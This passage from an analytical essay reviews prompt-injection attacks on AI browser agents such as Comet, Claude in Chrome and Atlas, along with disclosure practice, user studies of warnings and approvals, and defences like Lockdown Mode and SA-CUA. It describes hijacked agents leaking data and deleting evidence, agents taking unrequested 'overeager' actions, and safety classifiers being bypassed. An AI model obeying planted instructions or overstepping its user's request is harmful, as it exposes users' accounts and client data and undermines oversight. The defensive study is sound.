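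Google had fixed its part in early January and Microsoft on July 2, both before the September article. These two findings are in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, with severity scores of 8.8 out of 10 for Google's and 4.2 for Microsoft's. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no entry and rest on Forever Security's own account, though it says all five vendors paid it bounties, from $600 for Claude to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet. In November, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reported that extensions could also abuse a feature called Claude Dispatch to approve requests and run code through Claude's desktop app.

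All the extension attacks require the victim to have already installed a malicious extension, which is a problem even without an AI agent. The agent makes it much worse, because an extension that could previously do very little can now use everything the agent can access.

No one can reasonably expect a warning to list bugs that the vendor hasn't found. People know that software has bugs, and they rely on the vendor to fix them. But someone who has read only about prompt injection will probably watch for strange emails and websites, and may never think to check which extensions she has installed.

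### While the vendor knows and the user doesn't

Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. During that time the vendor knows about a specific attack that works on its product, while its users have at most a general warning. The table covers the cases where at least the month is known for both the report and the publication.

| Attack | Reported | Published | State at publication | Did the vendor's warning cover it? |
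|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment (Brave) | July 25, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Apparently fixed, but not fully | No warning found |
| Fellou, opening a page (Brave) | August 20, 2025 | October 21, 2025 | No fix recorded | Not known |
| Comet, screenshot (Brave) | October 1, 2025 | October 21, 2025 | No fix recorded | No warning found |
| Six products, puzzle (LayerX) | October 2025 to January 2026 | June 2026 | Fixed in Atlas only | Yes for Atlas and Claude |
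| Comet, calendar invitation (Zenity) | October 22, 2025 | March 2026 | Fixed in February | No warning found |
| Claude, email (Zenity) | December 2025 and January 2026 | August 2026 | Unpatched | Yes, but not its success in ask-first mode |
| Claude, page visit (Koi) | December 26, 2025 | March 2026 | Fixed | No |
| Atlas, comment on X (Zenity) | January 2026 | August 2026 | Unpatched | Only in general terms |

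There is a good case for vendors not disclosing an attack until they have fixed it. Attacking a browser agent may take no more skill than copying some text, and the same text could be used against everyone who has the product. Criminals would learn of an early announcement at once, but most users would never read it. Brave accepted this argument in October 2025, when it withheld details of a flaw in Opera Neon at the vendor's request and published them later.

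ShadowPrompt shows why researchers may need to keep an attack secret even after the first fix. Anthropic closed Koi's report on January 27 but reopened it two days later, because people with older versions of the extension would remain exposed until Arkose Labs repaired its code. If Koi had published on the day the new version came out, it would have endangered everyone who hadn't yet updated.

Vendors also differ from the researcher in Millum and Bromwich's example, who knows about a drug's risk and doesn't tell the volunteer. Telling the volunteer wouldn't make the drug more dangerous, but telling the public about an unfixed attack makes the attack more likely. A vendor that says nothing for three weeks while it works on a fix may therefore be acting in its users' interests.

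A company that stays silent about a flaw isn't acting with its users' informed consent. A user who installed Comet in November 2025 couldn't have known that Perplexity had been aware for weeks of a critical flaw exposing the files on her computer. If the silence was justified, it was because it protected her, which is also how Dougherty's medic has to justify treating a patient who can't be asked.

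That justification gets weaker the longer the flaw stays open. Silence protects users while a fix is on the way, but if the vendor has closed the report or considers the behaviour part of the product, no fix is coming. Notebookcheck reported that some of the vendors Zenity approached called the behaviour intended. Zenity's attacks on Claude and Atlas stayed private for about seven months and were still unpatched after that. Anyone else who discovered them in that time could have used them against people who hadn't been specifically warned.

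A vendor can also disclose part of what it knows. In late 2025, Perplexity could have told users that Comet's agent might open files on their computers, and advised them to keep their password managers locked, without mentioning calendar invitations. The warning would have given attackers only a small hint, since Comet opened local folders for any user who asked. Perplexity could also have switched off the agent's access to files until the fix was ready, which would have helped people who never read notices.

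Even a published attack may not tell users whether their own browser is vulnerable. Trail of Bits published working attacks on agentic browsers in January 2026 but didn't name the products, because the vendors had declined to coordinate the disclosure.

### Were any real users harmed?

None of these disclosures identifies a real victim. LayerX stole credentials it had prepared, Zenity took dummy passwords from its own test machine, and The Hacker News states that Forever Security's findings are demonstrations, not attacks seen in the wild. Consistent with this, Google's search of the public web found mostly crude injections in early 2026. The published evidence so far shows that criminals could do serious damage through browser agents, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

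The lack of known victims is only weakly reassuring, because a person whose inbox was copied while she read a summary would have little reason to blame the agent.

Criminals have already harmed people in closely related ways. *900,000 Users Hit as Chrome Extensions Steal AI Chat Data* (Underhill, 2026) reports that malicious extensions posing as productivity tools copied the AI conversations of more than 900,000 people. The thieves didn't use prompt injection or hijack an agent, but they got people to install a hostile extension, which is all an attacker would need to exploit the flaws that LayerX, Manifold and Forever Security found.

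Zenity also reported a live campaign in August 2026 that stole passwords and keys through "skills", add-on instructions that people install for AI agents. The affected family of skills had well over a million installs, although that number includes legitimate copies and isn't a count of victims. The campaign targeted programmers' computers and automated build systems, not browser agents, but it did involve criminals planting instructions for agents to follow, and doing so for gain.

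Many of the people who find these flaws have something to sell. Brave attacked Comet while developing a competitor to it. LayerX sells browser security and has since become part of Akamai. Koi ends its account of ShadowPrompt by inviting readers to book a product demonstration, and Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the same week it presented its attacks. Microsoft's gifts helped pay for Roesner and Kohlbrenner's academic study, which rated Microsoft's Edge among the safer browsers, though they published their test pages so that others can check the results.

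These interests give the discoverers a reason to choose dramatic examples and describe them in the most frightening terms, but they don't make the attacks unreal. Perplexity rated the file-theft attack Zenity reported as critical, Anthropic confirmed the flaw Koi reported within a day, and Google and Microsoft fixed the flaws reported in their own products. Claims that come only from the discoverer call for more caution, such as LayerX's statement that Perplexity ignored its report and Zenity's that its attack on Claude still worked in ask-first mode.

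## Do people understand the warning, and can they spot an attack?

Anthropic and OpenAI ask users to understand the risk before switching an agent on, to watch it for odd behaviour, and to look closely when it asks for approval. The disclosed attacks don't show whether people can do this, because the researchers usually acted as both attacker and victim. Since 2025, several groups have tested other people, mostly with simulated agents and small samples.

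### What users think the agent is doing

For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who already used agents such as Operator. Many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or passed on. One imagined a criminal taking control of the browser and sending email from the user's account, which comes close to prompt injection. But the interviews were about privacy, and 14 of the 15 participants were men, so we can't estimate from this study how many users understand the attack.

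People seem to judge what an agent is like mainly by its results. Users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) did this because the product lacked clear cues. This is a poor way to learn about prompt injection, because the agent in OpenAI's restaurant example could still return a good recommendation after leaking the reset code.

Technical users are more confident, perhaps too confident. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0 percent said they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6 percent had doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. In the interviews, which required longer explanations, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

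### Noticing a hijacked agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test of a vendor's warning. The researchers recruited 303 people online and had each do three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Every task contained an attack. Five of the nine scenarios used prompt injection, such as a hidden note in a CV that made the agent favour one applicant. In the other four, the researchers tampered with the agent's memory or tools. Participants didn't know this was a security study. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

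Each participant got one of three warnings. People noticed something wrong 8.6 percent of the time with a disclaimer at the start, 20.0 percent with a small reminder beside every response, and 25.0 percent with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output looked suspicious. Fewer people could correctly describe the attack, only 2.7 percent with the disclaimer and 17.2 percent with the alert.

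The disclaimer is the warning most like a paragraph in a launch post, and only 24 percent of participants noticed it. The alert helped more, but how much depended on how easily people could check the agent's work. With the alert, the share who noticed something wrong in a web search task rose from 9.8 percent to 50 percent. In the email task, where the agent leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3 to 15 percent. The email task is the one most like the attacks on Gmail. About 20 people seem to have done it with the alert, so 15 percent would be three people.

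Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took these messages as evidence that the system was well protected. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants were confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed attacks no more often than the rest.

The ranking of the three warnings is more believable than the exact percentages or the size of the gaps between them. Li and colleagues give two different sets of group sizes, and in one passage they present the 2.7 and 17.2 percent figures as rates of noticing. They also class 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, as having noticed an attack, so the lower rates probably count tasks rather than people. Nobody did the tasks without a warning, so the study can't show whether the disclaimer helped.

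### Staying alert

Vendors also need users to stay watchful after weeks without a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with basic Python skills a series of programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functionality.

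Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes).

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. The defects were also non-malicious errors in code that participants were supposed to check. An attacker would try to leave fewer signs, and a person using a browser agent may have no finished product to inspect.

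### Watching Operator on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are page designs that steer people into choices against their interests, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the recording, let it run to approve the agent's actions, or skip ahead to object.

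People avoided ten of the dark patterns more often when supervising than when working alone. Everyone avoided four others either way, and people did worse on two when supervising. The largest gain was on the ticked box, where avoidance rose from 33.3 to 80.0 percent. Each of these percentages is based on only about eleven people, so one person could shift a result by nine points.

Supervisors succeeded largely by being cautious. They often stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided dark patterns they hadn't recognised. Participants reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66 percent of cases when supervising, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Several supervisors had looked only at the product Operator picked, and one said of the others, "I did not even see other ones."

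The most worrying results involve the points where Operator paused. When the researchers ran it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Human supervisors did worst on those same five, with avoidance rates between 25 and about 82 percent. Three-quarters of them, for instance, ended up registering for an account they didn't need. Operator handed over the decision at the right moment, but the user often didn't notice the dark pattern. Supervisors approved actions by letting a video run, which is easier than pressing a button and may have lowered their avoidance rates.

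Dark patterns resemble prompt injection in that whoever controls the page is working against the user, and an agent may go along to finish its task. But designers make dark patterns for people to notice, so someone supervising the agent can at least see them, unlike an injection in hidden text. The harm from a dark pattern also tends to stay on one site, where the user buys an extra item or gives away an address, while an injection can send the agent into the user's email.

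That last difference might sometimes help a supervisor. People reacted when Operator behaved unexpectedly, as an agent does when it opens an inbox while it is supposed to be buying bin bags. They would have much less to react to if the user had asked for help with email, as in the resignation letter attack. The experiment gives some reason to think watching an agent is useful, but no reason to think people could recognise an injection from the page.

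### Do people read what they approve?

A confirmation request gives the user a last chance to stop a hijacked agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them, 20.6 percent approve by default, and a third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

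Salerno and colleagues also cite an estimate that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its permission prompts. Users could be reading the prompts and still approving that many, because most requests are probably harmless. About three-quarters of the practitioners said they check more closely when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain higher privileges.

The fact that professionals don't check requests is only partial evidence that the public can't. Professionals lose patience because there are so many requests, and there is no reason to expect other people to be more patient. But a programmer often runs an agent in an isolated environment and can restore an earlier version of the code, so approving without reading may be quite sensible. Programmers also have other ways to supervise. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of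 agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits in advance, planned work with the agent, watched it live and reviewed the work afterwards, though a later review can't undo the leak of a client's file.

Coding agents and browser agents also make different requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 31 of them to uninformative approval prompts. For example, a coding agent may ask to run a setup script without explaining what the script will do to the user's files. A browser agent can ask in plain language whether to send an email or buy a ticket, which most people can judge. Finally, 58.9 percent of the practitioners said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information, whereas many users of browser agents do so on the first day.

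*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides better evidence about the public. Yan recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. Together they approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40.3 percent.

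Yan had described each action plainly, so confusing wording can't explain the approvals. Twelve of the 34 people let the agent read private messages, and twelve let it read recent bank transactions. Thirty agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome, so not every approval was a mistake. Excluding that call, the approval rate was still 32 percent.

Other participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions. All the groups reported feeling highly in control. The accounts weren't real, which may have made people more relaxed, and the agent overreached with no attacker involved. An attacker could try to make a request look more like part of the task than the agent's requests did.

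### An approval screen that shows the whole consequence

Even a careful user can approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send her auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. She knows the auditor, the file name looks ordinary, and the request doesn't show that the file contains the full invoices.

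The researchers designed a screen that quotes the user's original instruction and states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. They compared it with three other screens, using 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
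| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| User's instruction and the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The log and the new screen contained the same facts, so comparing them shows whether assembling those facts for the reader helps. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent credible interval, the range of most plausible values under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The new screen may be a real improvement, but 20 people per group are too few to tell. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they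 describe the results as exploratory.

Giving people more information had already produced most of the fall in unsafe approvals, but it more than doubled the time they took. With the best screen, they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in ordinary use, where almost every request is legitimate and people get used to saying yes. The screen also depends on software that tracks what the agent has done. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2 percent of violations, and it would give a reviewer no help with the rest.

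### What happened with browser warnings

Web browsers have been warning people about dangerous sites for much longer. A certificate warning appears when the browser can't verify that a site is what it claims to be. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) tested such warnings on 100 people in a laboratory. When participants tried to reach their bank's website, 90 percent clicked through the warning in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55 percent did so in Firefox 3, where the warning had a different design. Results like these persuaded many security experts that users ignore warnings.

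*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) checked this against real behaviour, using data on more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through only 9 to 23 percent of the warnings about phishing and malicious software. For certificate warnings, the rate was 33.0 percent in Firefox but 70.2 percent in Chrome. The laboratory setting may explain part of the gap between these rates and those in the earlier studies. When other researchers repeated the 2009 experiment, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through.

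The difference between the two browsers suggests that a warning's design matters a great deal. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning, while Chrome required one. Firefox also remembered the user's choice by default, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. The browsers also had different users, so we can't tell from the figures how much each feature contributed. Similarly, in an earlier laboratory study of phishing that Akhawe and Felt review, attackers fooled none of the people who saw Firefox's interrupting warning, 45 percent of those who saw Internet Explorer's, and 90 percent of those who saw a passive notice that didn't block the page.

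People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Akhawe and Felt found signs of this in their data. False alarms make habituation worse, because people learn that nothing bad happens when they click through the warning. Felt's slides *Improving SSL warnings* list "warn only when under attack" as the first goal for a browser. They also list wrongly set computer clocks and website owners' mistakes among the causes of certificate errors.

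### A notice that is the same on every page

Browser warnings work as well as they do partly because they give users new information about a page. Nearly all phishing warnings in 2013 were correct, so a user who saw one learned that the page was probably dangerous. A standing notice about prompt injection is the same whether the next page is safe or hostile. A user who stopped work every time she remembered the notice would hardly use the agent, and the vendor expects her to carry on.

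A standing notice can still help users decide whether to install an agent or which accounts to connect, just as a leaflet about side effects can help patients decide whether to take a drug. But the notice can't help users pick out one malicious email among thousands.

Vendors could rely more on alerts triggered by a suspected attack, like the one OpenAI's retrained agent gave about the resignation letter email. But false alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages, one of them hostile, and its detector catches 90 percent of attacks but wrongly flags one safe page in a thousand. On average, it will raise about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones. Only about one alert in twelve will be genuine, so users would soon learn to dismiss them.

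Browser makers avoid asking users to make security decisions where possible. When a browser detects an attack with certainty, it blocks the page and doesn't let the user bypass the block. An agent vendor can likewise block injections that its classifier clearly recognises, so the user only has to judge the doubtful cases. If the classifier misses an attack, no alert appears and the user has only the standing notice to rely on.

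### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no published study of a vendor's actual prompt-injection warning, though OpenAI or Anthropic may have tested theirs privately. Li and colleagues wrote their own warnings, and Yan and Hossain and colleagues studied approvals. So nobody outside the companies appears to know whether someone who reads "the risk is not zero", or sees OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label, understands the risk well enough to consent to it.

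An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign ordinary users to see no warning, a vendor's exact text in its usual place, or a short rewritten version with a concrete example. Participants would then choose which realistic dummy accounts to connect and whether to stay logged out, to show whether the warning changed their behavior. A day later, the researchers would ask each person to describe something a hijacked agent could do and to say whether they would expect to see it happening.

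Participants would also need to use the agent for several weeks, with very few attacks among many safe tasks, because people behave differently when half the requests are unsafe. The researchers should count how often people stop safe tasks as well as how often they catch attacks, because otherwise a warning that only frightened people would look effective. The study would need about 200 people in each of three groups, or 600 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share of people who notice an attack, assuming each person faces only one.

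Browser-agent vendors could run part of this more easily than anyone else. Akhawe and Felt could measure real behaviour because Mozilla and Google were already collecting data from users who had agreed to share it. A vendor could show new users different wordings of the warning and publish how many in each group limited the agent's access.

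## Do the safety settings and advice give users a real choice?

A user who understands the warning still needs a reasonable way to act on it. The freelance bookkeeper can refuse to use a browser agent and keep opening her invoices by hand.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer settings and advice that should let users reduce the risk of using an agent while keeping much of its benefit. Whether this works depends on what each setting blocks and how much the agent can still do.

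### The advertised jobs and the discouraged ones

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* tells customers that Claude can navigate Slack, Google Calendar, Gmail, Google Docs and GitHub without detailed instructions, repeat tasks on a schedule, and keep working when the user switches tabs. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives an example that fits the bookkeeper exactly, in which Claude opens invoices, reads each one and builds a spreadsheet of the amounts and dates.

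On its safety page, Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information, work accounts with sensitive company data, and sites containing other people's personal information. The last item covers almost any inbox or Slack workspace. Anthropic also tells users to avoid sites with content from unknown sources, which would include email inboxes, since anyone can send an email.

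OpenAI's advertising conflicts less with its advice, mainly because OpenAI advises against fewer uses. It suggests using the cloud browser for tasks such as signing in to a utility account to compare plans and reconciling invoices in accounting software. For ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn, OpenAI suggested "avoiding sensitive logins". It tells cloud browser users to give clear instructions and review sensitive steps, but doesn't suggest that they avoid sensitive logins.

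OpenAI has long recommended narrow requests over broad ones like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". That probably helps, since a broad request makes planted text easier to mistake for part of the task. But the user in the resignation letter demonstration had asked only for an out-of-office reply, which was already a narrow request.

Someone who followed all of Anthropic's advice could still have Claude collect figures from published reports, compare products on manufacturers' own pages, fill in a form with details she wouldn't mind exposing, or use a few unimportant accounts, such as a shop's loyalty scheme. These jobs are useful, but an ordinary chatbot with web search can do many of them without access to her browser. Anthropic discourages most of the jobs that need an agent in a logged-in browser.

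The bookkeeper who hands Claude her invoices is therefore ignoring the safety advice by using the product as advertised. Anthropic also tells her that she remains responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on her behalf, including sending messages. If she loses client data, Anthropic can cite its safety advice, though she can respond that it advertised this use of the product.

### Keeping the agent out of accounts

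Logged-out mode in Atlas was the simplest control. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent didn't use the browser's existing cookies and couldn't enter the user's accounts without her specific approval. A hijacked agent could still recommend a bad product or leak what she had typed, but it had no access to her inbox. The drawback was that the agent couldn't do anything that required an account. The option disappeared along with Atlas.

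OpenAI's newer products offer part of the same protection. The cloud browser and the desktop app's built-in browser each keep their cookies separate from those in the user's everyday browser. But a login in the cloud browser lasts until it expires or the user clears it, so the agent can gain access to more accounts over time. And according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, when a task in the built-in browser requires signing in, ChatGPT may suggest moving to Chrome, where the extension can use the user's existing sessions. This is convenient, but it removes the separation between the agent's logins and the user's own.

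Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile. Each Chrome profile has its own cookies, so an agent in a profile that has never been signed in to the bank has no bank session to use. Anyone can set up a profile for free, but the user has to remember which one she is in and do the work that belongs in the other one by hand.

A separate profile also protects less than it seems to if it includes email, because many websites send password-reset links and login codes there. Zenity used such codes to take over Slack and X accounts. If the bookkeeper gives the agent access to her inbox, the agent may be able to get into accounts she deliberately left out of the profile.

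Site permissions work one website at a time. By default, OpenAI's cloud browser asks before it opens a new website. Users can block particular sites, have ChatGPT judge the address instead of asking them, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Claude can't open adult sites or known piracy sites. It can open financial sites with the user's permission, even though Anthropic strongly advises against using it to manage money.

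Blocking a site stops attacks that need the agent to open it. The Reddit comment that sent Comet to Gmail for a login code would have failed if Comet had been unable to open Gmail. But site permissions can't stop an attacker's email from hijacking an agent that the user has allowed to read and send mail.

Organisations get stricter versions of these controls. Administrators on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can set an allowlist, so that Claude opens only the sites on it. Anthropic leaves the extension off by default in organisations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Even after an owner turns the extension on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows some or changes the policy. The bookkeeper's clients may care just as much about their bank details, but she has no administrator, and her extension can open most websites by default.

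### Watching and approving

Watch Mode paused OpenAI's agent on certain sensitive sites unless the user was watching, so it took up the time that the agent was supposed to save. When Atlas launched, Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times.

OpenAI has since moved in the opposite direction. The cloud browser keeps working after the user closes her computer, and requires her confirmation before actions such as payments or bookings. This takes much less of her time. But if ChatGPT determines which actions need confirmation, a successful injection might make it skip that step.

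Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that users can choose between. In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. In "Automatically approve", it checks each action for danger, blocks those it judges unsafe and sometimes stops to ask. In "Skip all approvals", actions go ahead without any check. The current side panel starts in "Automatically approve", which Anthropic made the browser default in August 2026. This mode uses more of the customer's usage allowance than the others, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that users can switch it off.

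Anthropic has a good case for this default. In its coding product, users reject only 3 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. So for many people, the alternative to automatic screening is no review. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it disguised a dangerous command as a routine request. The 1,053 paid testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode caught it 89 percent of the time.

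These figures are about coding, and they come from the company that chose the default. The bookkeeper would probably find "Send this file to an unknown address?" easier to judge than a programmer's command. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, automatic screening missed 17 percent of real "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes beyond its instructions. Still, the evidence that people review approval requests badly is strong enough that automatic screening is probably the safer default for most users.

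The choice between the first two modes is awkward. Anthropic attributes auto mode's extra usage to extra checking, which suggests that a user who switches to manual approval loses the automatic check on actions. Anthropic suggests watching closely or switching to manual for tasks that involve money, important files or messages sent in the user's name. A cautious user would presumably want both kinds of check for these tasks, but Anthropic describes no mode that screens every action and also asks the user to approve it.

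Asking users to approve a plan may make better use of their attention than asking them to approve individual requests. According to Anthropic's data, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may be rejecting bad programming ideas more often than dangerous ones, but they do seem to read the plans. In manual mode, the older version of Claude's side panel listed the sites Claude would visit and the approach it would take, and Claude had to ask before departing from that plan. The newer panel doesn't produce a plan for approval, although users can switch back to the older one.

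### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to stop stolen data from leaving ChatGPT. A hijacked model can send data out by opening a web address that contains it, because the attacker's server records every address requested from it. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no request to the attacker. It also can't use Agent Mode, run deep research or download files for analysis. An attacker's planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

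When OpenAI introduced the setting in February 2026, only organisations could use it. OpenAI said it was for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams, and was "not necessary for most users". From June 4, OpenAI extended it to personal accounts, for people who wanted a more conservative ChatGPT when working with sensitive information.

The bookkeeper fits that description, and she could sensibly turn on Lockdown Mode before uploading a client's accounts to ChatGPT. But the mode disables the browser agent rather than making it safer. In organisations, administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available, so an employee might be able to read from a trusted app but not write to it. Personal users mostly get a fixed set of restrictions, although they can turn the mode off for a single chat.

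The setting also has gaps that its name might lead people to overlook. OpenAI warns on a help page that the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, but doesn't explain there what it does to the cloud browser. A flaw in ChatGPT also let data get out despite Lockdown Mode until OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

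### Accepting a limit instead of a probability

The bookkeeper can understand and act on "this agent cannot reach my bank" without a figure such as "attacks succeed 0.5 percent of the time," which she can't turn into a personal risk.

Even if a user doesn't know how likely a hijacking is, her expected loss from one can't exceed the most it could make her lose. Suppose the agent's profile is signed in only to an office-supplies shop, where she has $100 of store credit and no saved card. The worst likely result is that she loses the credit and a stranger learns her address and what she has ordered. She can decide whether she would accept that even if a hijacking were certain. People make the same kind of decision when they take a little cash to a crowded market and leave their savings at home.

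Setting a limit doesn't work for every loss. No one can cap the harm from a leaked client file, and the file isn't the bookkeeper's to risk. She also needs to know what else an account gives access to, and people may not realize that their email can be used to get into their other accounts. The limit also has to hold even when a prompt injection has fooled the model.

Vendors don't always make clear which of their limits would reliably stop an agent. Anthropic lists actions that Claude is "prohibited from" taking even with the user's permission, including making purchases, permanently deleting files, and carrying out instructions found in emails or web content. Ordinary software could block a purchase at a known checkout page, but no fixed rule can stop a model from following planted instructions. Anthropic doesn't explain which prohibitions are written into code. It also lists entering sensitive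 data as prohibited on its safety page, but says in its permissions guide that Claude may do so with the user's explicit permission.

| Limit | What enforces it | What happens if the model obeys an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Separate profile or separate browser | The agent lacks the cookies for other accounts | Those accounts stay closed unless the agent can reset their passwords |
| Allowlist or blocked site | Software around the model | Other sites stay closed, but permitted sites are exposed |
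| Lockdown Mode | Software that turns off network features | Data can't leave by the closed routes, apart from bugs |
| Manual approval | A pause, then the user's judgement | The user may or may not notice |
| Automatic approval | A classifier | The classifier blocks most dangerous actions, without a guarantee |
| Ban on following instructions in emails and pages | The model's training | The ban has already failed |

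OpenAI has called deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging", but it says Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools. Both statements can be true, because engineers can stop a program from opening a network connection even when the model inside it follows injected instructions.

In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues that even a 1 percent vulnerability rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to banking, email and company systems. Vardanyan concludes that developers should build specialised tools with limits in code rather than general agents that judge for themselves what is safe. Vardanyan founded FillApp, a browser-agent company that sells such a tool, and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits the argument from limits. A tool that could only read invoices and write to one spreadsheet would do the bookkeeper's job without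 being able to email anyone.

Limits enforced in code take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent from the rest of the computer as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A vendor can do that work once for a narrow tool, but users of a general agent have to do much of it themselves.

### Separating instructions from untrusted text

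Researchers have tried to build such limits into general agents, so that users don't have to choose between a useful agent and a safe one. An influential design is CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, which splits the work between two models. One plans the task from the user's request and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text but can't use any tools. Software around them tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks consequential actions that depend on untrusted data. If an email tells the agent to send a resignation letter, only the model that can't send anything reads that instruction.

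This is harder to do in a browser, as Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) explain in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. A screenshot mixes a website's own buttons with text from strangers, and the same click can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is under the cursor. An earlier adaptation called CaMeL-CUA avoids the problem by never showing the planning model the screen, which makes many tasks impossible.

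Their own system, SA-CUA, first covers the whole screen, then uncovers the parts that only the website's operator can change, such as menus, and shows the result to the planning model. If the task needs something from a covered part, a second model extracts it. The planner can't see it or base an important action on it until software has checked it against an independent source. For example, an email address in a message has to match one in the user's contact book. An attacker can make that check fail but can't get an address of their choosing through it.

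The researchers tested the three kinds of agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner. The first two columns of results cover 65 tasks in which planted text presented a harmful action as a necessary step. The last column covers 99 ordinary web tasks with no attack.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 38.5% | 98.5% | 91.9% |
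| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 81.5% | 49.5% |

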